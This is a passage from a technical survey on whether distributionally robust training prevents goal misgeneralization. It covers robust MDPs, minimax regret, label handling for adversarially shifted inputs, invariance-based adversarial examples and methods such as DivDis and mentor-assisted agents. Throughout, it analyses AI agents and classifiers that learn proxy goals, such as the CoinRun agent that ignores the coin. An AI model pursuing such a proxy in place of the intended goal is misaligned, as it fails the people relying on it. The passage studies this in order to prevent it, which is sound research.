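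An extra unit of capacity saves 9 when the extreme event occurs, so it is worth building once the event's probability exceeds 4.4%. The robust plan therefore adds 1.5 units, the maximum, while the plan for the observed distribution adds 0.5.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues measure distance by a weighted sum of transport distance and KL divergence,

$$(1-\beta)\,W_c(Q,P)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P).$$

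With $\beta=0.97$, the extreme event's worst-case probability falls to 4.79%. That is still slightly above the break-even point, so in this small problem the remedy reduces the distortion without removing the case for the extra capacity. The effect was clearer when they planned wind, solar and storage for a five-node test grid, using ten years of weather and demand data:

| | Transport ball | Combined set |
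|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the extreme scenario (observed: 2.2%) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Planned storage (MWh) | 55.5 | 27.7 |
| Daily cost in normal test conditions (million yuan) | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| Unmet demand in extreme test conditions (MWh per day) | 166.4 | 165.2 |

The combined set lowered normal costs by 8.5%, and the cheaper plan was no less reliable in extreme conditions. The extra caution from using the transport ball therefore had no measurable benefit, at least on this grid.

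However, the remedy weakens the defense against goal misgeneralization, which depends on the adversary making distinguishing cases common, because those cases are also rare. With $\beta=0.97$, the combined distance from training to deployment in the ten-door example is 3.2 when displaced coins make up 2% of training and 5.2 when they make up 0.2%. If there are none, the distance is infinite, as it is for KL divergence alone. A designer would need some other way to tell whether a rare case is a disaster given too much weight or a counterexample given too little.

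### Accuracy and robustness in deep networks

Most measurements of what worst-case training gives up in neural networks come from adversarial training, in which an attacker may alter every image by a limited amount. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts the early explanations for the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict under certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that predict well but can be disrupted by small alterations. Later methods balanced the two aims in one objective or used additional unlabeled data to improve both.

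A small example shows how robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose the right answer is +1 or −1. One feature equals the answer 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features is 0.3 times the answer plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If an adversary can shift every feature by 0.6, it can reverse the weak signal, and the sum's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The first feature keeps its sign under such a shift, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays at 95%. Choosing this classifier for its robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points.

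*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on unaltered images across 186 robust image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. The last column compares each model's accuracy on these images with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

| Images and limit on alterations | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average gap to ordinary training |
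|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. Among exact matches, the gaps range from 4 to 14 points. Training data and methods also differed, so the gaps do not perfectly isolate the effect of robustness. The best models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones, though its accuracy on unaltered images is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

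The loss of ordinary accuracy varies with the task and the radius. On handwritten digits, the method of Sinha and colleagues lost none. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when one CIFAR-10 method switched to a larger perturbation budget of 10/255 partway through training, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

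### Decisions over many steps

Caution compounds when an agent acts repeatedly. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by its states, actions and rewards, and by transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A robust MDP replaces the single list of transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidates and looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,T),$$

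where $R(\pi,T)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $T$, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1.

For general sets, even evaluating one policy's worst case is NP-hard, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves. The difficulty comes from constraints that link states, so that the adversary's choice in one state limits its choices elsewhere. Rectangularity removes the links. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary may choose the transitions out of each state independently of all other states, and sa-rectangular if it may also choose separately for each action. In the sa-rectangular case, the best worst-case value $v(s)$ of starting in state $s$ satisfies

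$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The minimization now involves one state and one action at a time. An algorithm can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that non-rectangular sets have no such update.

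A drawback of rectangular sets is that they may include combinations the designer considers impossible. Suppose the agent starts at door 1, sees the coin behind door 10 and has to cross nine floor tiles to reach it. The designer knows that at most one tile is loose, and that a loose tile gives way 5% of the time, ending the attempt. Crossing then has a worst-case loss of 0.05, while staying put has a loss of 0.1, so the agent should cross. But the smallest rectangular set that contains these possibilities lets every tile be loose at once. In that case the chance of getting across is only $0.95^9$, or 63%. The worst-case loss rises to 0.37, and the agent stays put, as it would whenever it had to cross more than two tiles.

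Adding cases to the uncertainty set as a precaution can also remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing at random forever is worth about 2.4, while a policy that remembers the first outcome and chooses correctly from then on is worth 4.3. If the designer adds all intermediate probabilities to make the set convex, it includes a case in which both actions succeed half the time. The agent has nothing to learn in that case, so the best guarantee falls back to 2.4.

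Several methods try to reduce this timidity. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weaker forms of rectangularity that remain tractable, including one in which a few shared factors determine the transitions. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a single budget shared by all states, which makes the uncertainty set narrower but harder to handle. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman and Mann, 2018) averages over the set instead of taking its worst member. If each tile had a 10% chance of being loose, this criterion would put the loss from crossing at about 0.04, so the agent would cross, but without a worst-case guarantee.

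An adversary that is too strong can interfere with training. In the control experiments of *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021), the adversary sometimes kept the algorithm from finding a policy that could do the task, and training ended with a pessimistic policy. The researchers had to tune the set of allowed perturbations by hand.

### Measuring regret instead of loss

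The main reply to these problems is to judge a model against what is achievable. For a distribution $Q$, a model's regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta',Z)].$$

Conservatism is therefore the regret of the robust model in likely conditions. Minimax regret optimization looks for the model whose highest regret over the ambiguity set is lowest. In the calm and windy rooms, opening the door has a regret of 0 and 0.05 respectively, while leaving the doors closed has a regret of 0.08 and 0. Of these two policies, regret favors opening the door. (Opening it 62% of the time would do better still, with a highest regret of about 0.03.)

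Using regret also removes the effect of the empty rooms, because every policy has the same loss there and therefore no regret. An adversary that can multiply weights by 20 now maximizes the proxy's regret, at 0.4, by putting 40% of the weight on displaced coins. The intended rule's highest regret is zero, even though the two had equal worst-case losses.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, isolate this problem in a prediction task. The outcome is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, where $\mu$ may lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1. The model predicts a number $f$ and has a squared-error loss of

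$$(f-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The second term is noise, which no prediction can reduce. It is largest at $\mu=1/2$, so DRO predicts 1/2 and has regret 1/4 if $\mu$ is 1. Minimax regret predicts 3/4, and its regret never exceeds 1/16.

Their main theorem extends this advantage to models trained on a finite sample. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the ambiguity set consists of finitely many reweightings of the training distribution, none of which multiplies a case's weight by more than $B$. With high probability, the trained model's regret under every one of them is at most the lowest highest regret that any model can achieve, plus a sampling error of order

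$$\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}+B/n,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest average squared weight. The order hides a factor for the number of candidate models and distributions. If one model is nearly the best under every distribution, the trained model does nearly as well as that model everywhere. The corresponding bound for DRO is only as good as the loss under the noisiest distribution.

This suits goal misgeneralization, because a policy that competently pursues the intended goal should be close to optimal under any distribution with correct feedback. For the ten doors with *a* = 0.02, deployment multiplies the weight of a displaced coin by 45, and $\sigma^2$ is 40.5. With 10,000 cases, the sampling error is about 0.07, not counting the hidden factor. With *a* = 0, the theorem gives no guarantee in deployment, because it covers only reweightings.

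Regret can also choose badly. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two distributions and three models, here with one of their quantities set to 0.01:

| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks model B, which scores 0.01 higher than C under the first distribution and 0.5 lower under the second. DRO picks C, arguably the better choice. Minimax regret favors B because it measures regret under the first distribution against model A's perfect score, which neither B nor C comes close to. A proxy that works perfectly in training but fails elsewhere could have the same effect when no available model does well in both places.

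*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows how much the choice of criterion matters, using the example of a seller who buys newspapers at 0.1, sells them at 2 and expects a demand of about 100. The seller orders 116.6 papers under average-case training, 111.5 under DRO and 125.5 under minimax regret. Compared with average-case training, DRO raises the worst-case profit only from 167.36 to 167.57, but raises the highest regret from 6.04 to 8.79. Minimax regret lowers the highest regret to 3.07 by increasing the order, since an unsold paper costs the seller much less than a missed sale.

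Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for some quadratic losses, average-case training already minimizes the highest regret over a transport ball of any radius, so the regret criterion adds no protection. Computing the highest regret over such a ball is also NP-hard, even for some simple losses whose worst-case value is easy to compute.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies regression with several outputs, where that quadratic result does not apply. In this setting, average-case training can have unlimited regret. DRO's regret is limited, but it can exceed the best achievable rate by a factor of about the square root of the number of outputs. This happens because unpredictable noise in many outputs can lead DRO to put too much weight on one input, even though that noise cancels out of regret. Minimax regret and a simpler method that penalizes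 the largest singular value of the model's weights both achieve the best rate. In the paper's simulations, however, average-case training beat all the robust methods when the supplied radius was far larger than the actual shift.

### Caution when the goal may be wrong

So far, we have treated caution as a drawback, assuming that a bolder agent would do the right thing. Suppose instead that a trained agent follows the proxy with probability $h$ and the intended rule otherwise. Without moving coins or loose tiles, its expected deployment loss is $0.9h$, while leaving the doors closed has a loss of 0.1. Leaving the doors closed is therefore better when $h$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11%.

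Selective caution is better still. An agent that opens door 10 when the coin is there and otherwise leaves the doors closed has a loss of 0.002 in training and 0.09 in deployment, a tenth of the proxy's. It never pursues the wrong goal where the goals conflict, and it is still useful in familiar conditions. This advantage depends on inaction being fairly harmless, so it would not hold for a car that stops in fast traffic.

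Robust classifiers may lose some accuracy because they stop using features that predict the right answer only in the training distribution. A model that drops such a feature will score lower on test data from that distribution but higher on data where the feature no longer predicts the answer. The accuracy gaps that Bunzel measured do not show how much of the loss comes from dropping these features and how much comes from dropping features that would have stayed reliable.

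Protection against a wrong goal also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), agents were uncertain about the reward and learned an ensemble of reward functions. Agents that optimized robustly over the ensemble drove more slowly in an unfamiliar environment and hit fewer obstacles than non-robust agents, which almost always drove at full speed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also treats pessimism as a safety property, and uses a mentor to keep the agent's performance from falling too low. A robust MDP with a single fixed reward includes no uncertainty about the goal. If its agent has learned the proxy, preparing for loose tiles will make it better at reaching door 10, wherever the coin is.

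## Whether shifted cases carry the right feedback

Most of the calculations so far have scored moved coins by the intended goal, so that moving the coin to door 9 made door 9 the right answer. The second premise of the defense requires exactly this, and supervised learning often violates it. A supervised training case consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, the recorded right answer. When an adversary creates a new input, nobody has recorded an answer for it, and the usual practice is to keep the old one. The infinite ground cost that Sinha and colleagues put on label changes has this effect:

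$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=c_x(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}.$$

Here $c_x$ is the cost of changing the input. A ball of any radius then contains only altered inputs with their original labels. This is reasonable when the alterations are too small to change the right answer, but moving the coin changes it.

### The ten doors with old labels

With *a* = 0, every training case shows the coin behind door 10 and has the label "open door 10". Suppose the adversary moves the coin to door 9 and keeps the label. The proxy still opens door 10, so it has zero loss wherever the coin goes. The intended rule opens door 9 and has a loss of 1. With a radius of $r$, the adversary can move a share $r$ of the coins by one door. The intended rule then has a worst-case loss of $\min(1,r)$ and the proxy has none, so robust training favors the wrong goal.

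| | Worst-case loss of the proxy | Worst-case loss of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, moved coins keep the old label | 0 | min(1, *r*) |
| *a* = 0, intended goal scores moved coins | min(1, *r*) | 0 |
| *a* = 0.02, moved coins keep the old label | 0.02 | min(1, *r*) |
| *a* = 0.02, intended goal scores moved coins | min(1, 0.02 + *r*) | 0 |

The third row is the most troubling. With *a* = 0.02, average-case training correctly prefers the intended rule. The adversary can't raise the proxy's loss, because the proxy is right whenever the label is door 10 and already wrong in all other cases. But it can raise the intended rule's loss, so at any radius above 0.02 robust training prefers the proxy and overrides correct evidence that average-case training would have used.

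A simulator avoids the problem if it computes the reward for each new situation from the intended goal. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored every level of their gridworlds with the true reward and used the proxy reward only to evaluate the finished agents.

Old labels can also be right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a classifier trained on cows in front of grass and camels in front of sand. If an adversary puts a cow on sand, the label "cow" is still right, and a classifier that judges by the background gets a high loss. Old labels therefore penalize a proxy that depends on a feature irrelevant to the intended goal. But they favor a proxy that leaves out a feature the goal depends on, as when the CoinRun agent ignored the coin and the small language models ignored the content of options A to D.

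### The identification argument

If the coin were decoration and the designer wanted door 10 open, the old labels would be right and robust training would choose the right rule. With *a* = 0, the training data doesn't show which of the two rules the designer wants. Lee and colleagues call such data underspecified and cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, for the idea. The argument as applied to DRO has three premises.

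1. Two goals call for the same answer in every training case.
2. The training objective depends only on the data, the loss function and the ambiguity set, which the designer builds from the data, a ground cost and a radius.
3. The designer would choose the same loss function, ground cost and radius whichever of the two goals was the intended one.

The objective is therefore the same under both goals, and so are its solutions. If no action can satisfy both goals in a share $\delta$ of deployment cases, any model's failure rates under the two goals add up to at least $\delta$, so the model fails in at least $\delta/2$ of cases under one of them. In the ten-door example, $\delta$ is 0.9, so every policy fails at least 45% of the time under at least one goal. A policy that chooses between the two rules by tossing a coin fails exactly 45% of the time under each goal.

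The argument applies equally to average-case training. It matters for DRO because the adversary seemed able to produce the missing situations. A transport ball does contain those inputs, but their labels come from the old data. A divergence ball keeps the labels as accurate as they were but contains no new inputs.

Neural networks have inductive biases that may favor the intended goal. The argument doesn't rule this out, since it concerns the objective and not the model that training finds. But any success would then be due to the network and not to DRO. With old labels, the objective also favors the unintended rule, which has a worst-case loss of zero, compared with $\min(1,r)$ for the intended rule. An inductive bias toward the intended rule would have to overcome that difference.

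Another reply is to reject the third premise and put knowledge of the goal into the ground cost. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show how much knowledge this could take in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. Constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had it could solve the task by giving each new input the answer of its nearest labeled example.

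This result concerns complete alignment, and partial knowledge is easier to get. A designer who knows only that lighting is irrelevant can let training vary the lighting and effectively rule out all other changes. The old labels then stay correct, and training will penalize any proxy that depends on lighting, but not "open door 10", because the coin never moves.

The designer could also let the adversary change labels. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) gives each change of label a finite cost $\kappa$ and notes that an infinite cost amounts to assuming that the recorded answers are exact. In the ten-door example with *a* = 0, the adversary can defeat the intended rule by moving the coin one door or by changing the label, whichever is cheaper, but it can defeat the proxy only by changing the label. The worst-case losses are therefore

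$$\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r}{\min(1,\kappa)}\Big)\ \text{for the intended rule and}\ \min\!\Big(1,\frac{r}{\kappa}\Big)\ \text{for the proxy.}$$

At a radius of 0.5 with $\kappa=2$, the two values are 0.5 and 0.25. If $\kappa$ is 1 or less, they are equal. Lowering the cost of label changes can therefore remove the preference for the proxy but never produce a preference for the intended rule. That would require moving the coin and the label together to cost less than moving the coin alone, and a designer who sets the costs this way has encoded the intended goal in them.

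### Input shift and conditional shift

An input shift changes how often situations occur, but not the right answer for each. A conditional shift changes the right answer for a given input, often because something relevant is unobserved. If the coin were sometimes a worthless copy and the agent couldn't tell, the right action would vary even when the agent saw the same thing.

Goal misgeneralization is closer to input shift. In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin without changing what the agent was supposed to do. Shah and colleagues' definition also fits input shift, because it requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes cases where the input doesn't reveal the right action. But when *a* = 0, the data contain no answer for a coin behind door 9, so "the same answer as before" has a meaning only for someone who already knows the goal.

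An adversary that keeps old labels turns this input shift into a conditional shift. Suppose *a* is 0.02 and the adversary moves 1% of all coins from door 10 to door 9, which takes a transport budget of only 0.01. About 0.22% of cases now have the coin behind door 9 with the label "door 9", and 1% have it there with the label "door 10". A model that fits this distribution should open door 10 when the coin is behind door 9, because that matches the label 82% of the time.

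### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. An ordinary adversarial example changes a model's answer but not the right answer. They studied the reverse, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example, in which someone alters an input enough to change the right answer but the model's answer stays the same.

Researchers altered handwritten digits from MNIST so that no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm made 100 images by searching slightly rotated or shifted pictures of other digits for close matches, and one of the researchers made 50 more by hand. Forty people labeled a mixture of altered and original digits. At least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

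The team then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any alteration of this size. On the algorithm's images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labelers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy as agreement with the original labels.

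Networks without any defense did better on such images. When the algorithm could change each pixel by up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images that changed people's answers, while a network trained against alterations of that size agreed on none. Few images changed people's answers at this limit, but the pattern held across several defenses, and training against larger alterations reduced agreement further. Adding small rotations and shifts to training improved agreement, though networks trained against large alterations still did worse than the undefended one.

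Tramèr and colleagues explain the effect with features that are too robust, using a model that closely resembles goal misgeneralization. In the model, the sign of one feature, which is always +1/2 or −1/2, determines the right answer. A second feature, which is always +1 or −1, has the same sign as the first in 99% of the collected data but only 50.5% of the time in the world at large, because the data collectors left out unusual cases. An adversary that can shift every feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. Robust training therefore relies on the second feature, a proxy that is harder to disturb, and gets 99% accuracy under attack.

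A small experiment by Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, comes close to comparing old and new labels directly. They first trained an MNIST network against ordinary adversarial examples. Its accuracy on those rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on 100 images whose meaning had been changed fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then continued training on 500 more images of this kind. Agreement fell to 28.0% when these images kept the labels of the original digits. It rose to 67.0% when ten people labeled them, although accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples dropped to 52.1%. Training a network on both kinds of example at once, with human labels, gave 71.0% and 79.0%.

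Results on photographs are less uniform. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a picture of a goose until people would see a terrier, while the network remained confident that it showed a goose. They then blended original pictures with pairs of such altered ones and measured the network's average confidence in the original class. For ResNet-50, a common design, average confidence was 0.56 after ordinary training and 0.83 after adversarial training, so the adversarially trained network responded less to real changes. For a transformer, the figure fell from 0.68 to 0.59, partly because the adversarially trained version was less confident to begin with.

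*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers evidence in favor of robust training. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that a network confidently assigns to a class and measured in how many independent directions these images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have fewer directions, though even the most robust still had far more than real photographs do. These results are compatible with the findings on MNIST, because Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and searched the whole space of images, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked at meaningful changes close to real examples, where old labels mislead.

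### Wrong labels at ordinary radii

An altered image can stop fitting its original label even when the change stays within limits that researchers treat as imperceptible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images. By their judgments, 727 no longer fitted the original label, about 7% of the full test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same "wrong" class. The exact share is uncertain with so few judges, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a few classes, agreed with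 the class that the attacker had aimed for.

Wrong labels become more frequent as the radius grows. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) prove in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that, under smoothness assumptions, the share of wrong labels has a lower bound that rises with the radius while the radius is small. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) report in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that an image of a frog altered by up to 16/255 per pixel can look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still labels it "frog". When they doubled the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 in one standard method, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. Some of the conservatism described in the previous section may therefore come from wrong feedback.

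Both teams propose to correct the labels automatically. Dong and colleagues replace them with the predictions of an adversarially trained classifier. Addepalli and colleagues blend the network's prediction for the original image with its prediction for a more strongly altered version. These corrections can reduce errors when the network has already learned roughly the right concept of each class, but they add no information about which goal the designer intended. In the ten-door example, a model that follows the proxy would still wrongly label a coin behind door 9 "open door 10".

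### New labels for new cases

The most direct remedy is for a person to label the moved cases. One correct label for a coin behind door 9 rejects the plain proxy, but not policies that follow the coin only near door 10. Rejecting all of those could take a label for each of the nine doors. Realistic tasks need many more labels, and an adversary that creates new inputs at every training step, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues, would need new labels each time. Addepalli and colleagues consider this too expensive to do during training.

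Additional data can also help by isolating an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) study language models whose training examples always show a wanted and an unwanted trait together. They first train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and attach it while training a second one on the examples that show both traits, then discard the frozen one. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

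In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher. The models learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training contained no unencoded French. On average over nine such tests, the method's variants balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than four existing methods did, though the confidence intervals were wide. The identification argument doesn't apply to the separate data, because they differ depending on which trait is unwanted. But someone has to name that trait in advance, so the method lacks the main attraction of worst-case training.

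### Training several hypotheses that disagree

Lee and colleagues avoid naming the proxy by learning several rules and asking about the cases on which they differ. Their method, DivDis, needs labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from the new environment. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, $f_1,\dots,f_N$, to minimize

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_i,p).$$

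The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabeled inputs, which is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer relies on the same feature. In the last term, $\hat p_i$ is how often head $i$ gives each answer on the unlabeled inputs, and $p$ is how often the designer expects each answer there. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head becomes the model.

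The DivDis paper tests its method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, after removing every training picture where the bird and background didn't match. In the group of pictures where each method did worst, DivDis with two heads got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. With four labels from the new environment, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

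Another test joined a picture of a digit to a picture of a car or truck, with the digit always matching the vehicle in training. DivDis got over 75% right when the digit and vehicle no longer always matched. Group DRO, which minimizes the worst loss over known groups, did no better than chance, as expected from the identification argument. DivDis's advantage is less reliable when training data already contain counterexamples. On a standard task with photographs of faces, when the researchers tuned both methods for the worst group, DivDis got only 55.0% right in that group, against 81.1% for the best competing method.

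The ten-door example with *a* = 0 shows how much the last term of the objective can matter. The proxy, a head that always opens door 10, gives a constant answer, and a constant is statistically independent of everything, even a copy of itself. Two copies of the proxy would fit the training data and count as perfectly diverse. The last term doesn't penalize them if the designer takes $p$ from the training labels, which are all door 10. It does so only if the designer expects the answers to vary in the new environment.

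Once one head follows the proxy and another follows the intended rule, a single label is enough to choose between them if it comes from an input on which they disagree. If they disagree on only 2% of the new inputs, a person labeling inputs at random would need 149 labels for a 95% chance of including such an input.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent could also request the missing feedback while it is in use. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and an expert agent with the coin placed at random. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with random coin placement, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

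In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take, for example when no action had a high probability. With each of the five measures of uncertainty, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when requests were rare. But most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's placement was the actual difference from training.

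The researchers next used an anomaly detector, a model that flags inputs unlike those in training. It did somewhat better with the agent's internal representation of the scene than with the raw image, but neither version clearly beat an agent that asked at random moments. Random asking also did significantly better than asking when uncertain. The test may have favored random asking because the coin was out of its usual place in most levels. Similarly, a random request in the ten-door deployment corrects a mistake 90% of the time, but it would do so only 2% of the time if 2% of deployment cases were distinguishing ones.

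To find out how good the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained policies in the test environment itself to decide when to ask. These did far better than every other method. The policy that saw the raw image asked at 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin at all. That may not be true in general, since the coin slightly influenced the agents that Langosco and colleagues studied. Still, an agent that represents the coin so faintly has little basis for noticing that the coin has moved. The raw image shows the coin in so few pixels that a general-purpose anomaly detector easily misses it.

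## Reweighting rare counterexamples in classifiers

If the training data already contain a few distinguishing cases, the adversary can give them more weight without creating inputs that need new labels. Researchers have tested this kind of DRO most thoroughly on classifiers that rely on a misleading feature, a problem known as spurious correlation. The standard benchmark is Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures that Lee and colleagues also used. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, which leaves 240 distinguishing cases, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land.

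A classifier that judges by the background resembles an agent with a proxy goal, and it may still be able to recognize the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, this rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network could recognize the birds, but the background overrode that ability when it was present.

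Classifiers are only a partial analogy for goal misgeneralization. Like the ten-door agent, a classifier gives a single answer and needs no skill to reach a wrong outcome. In most of these benchmarks, researchers also know the misleading feature and have correctly labeled examples of every combination of bird and background. Success on them is therefore good evidence that reweighting can weaken a known proxy, but weaker evidence that it can weaken one nobody has identified.

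### How much weight a rare case can gain

Suppose the adversary may multiply the weight of any training case by at most $k$. In the ten-door example with *a* = 0.02, the proxy fails in 2% of cases, so the adversary gives those cases as much weight as it can. The proxy's worst-case loss is

$$\min(1,\,0.02k).$$

With *a* = 0, the proxy makes no errors in training, and its worst-case loss is 0 for every $k$.

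| Largest multiple $k$ | *a* = 0.02 | *a* = 0.002 | *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average-case training) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 450 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

$k$ must be at least 45 to cover deployment when $a$ is 0.02, and at least 450 when $a$ is 0.002. As before, the larger loss prevents imprecise training from returning the proxy.

### When the worst case gives the same ranking as the average

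The comparison changes if no available model is perfect. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, over a divergence ball of any positive radius. Write $e(\theta)$ for a model's error rate on the training distribution and $R(\theta)$ for its worst-case loss. They prove that for any two models, if $R(\theta_1)<1$, then

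$$R(\theta_1)<R(\theta_2)\iff e(\theta_1)<e(\theta_2).$$

If a classifier has a worst-case loss of 1, every classifier with the same or a higher error rate does too. Worst-case and average-case training rank classifiers with a worst-case loss below 1 in the same order.

The proof relies on the loss having only two values, so the adversary gains nothing by giving two errors different weights. If it replaces the weights of all errors by their average, and does the same for all correct answers, the expected loss stays the same and the divergence can't rise, because $\phi$ is convex. The worst-case loss therefore depends on the model only through its error rate. If the error rate rises, the adversary can spread the same total weight over more errors. Each weight is then closer to 1, which leaves part of the radius for the adversary to use to raise the loss further.

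An adversary that can give each example a weight of at most $k$ produces the same ranking, since its worst-case loss is $\min(1,k\,e)$. Suppose we compare the proxy with an agent that follows the coin but misjudges its position in the 3% of rooms that are badly lit, wherever the coin is, and that the lighting is the same in deployment.

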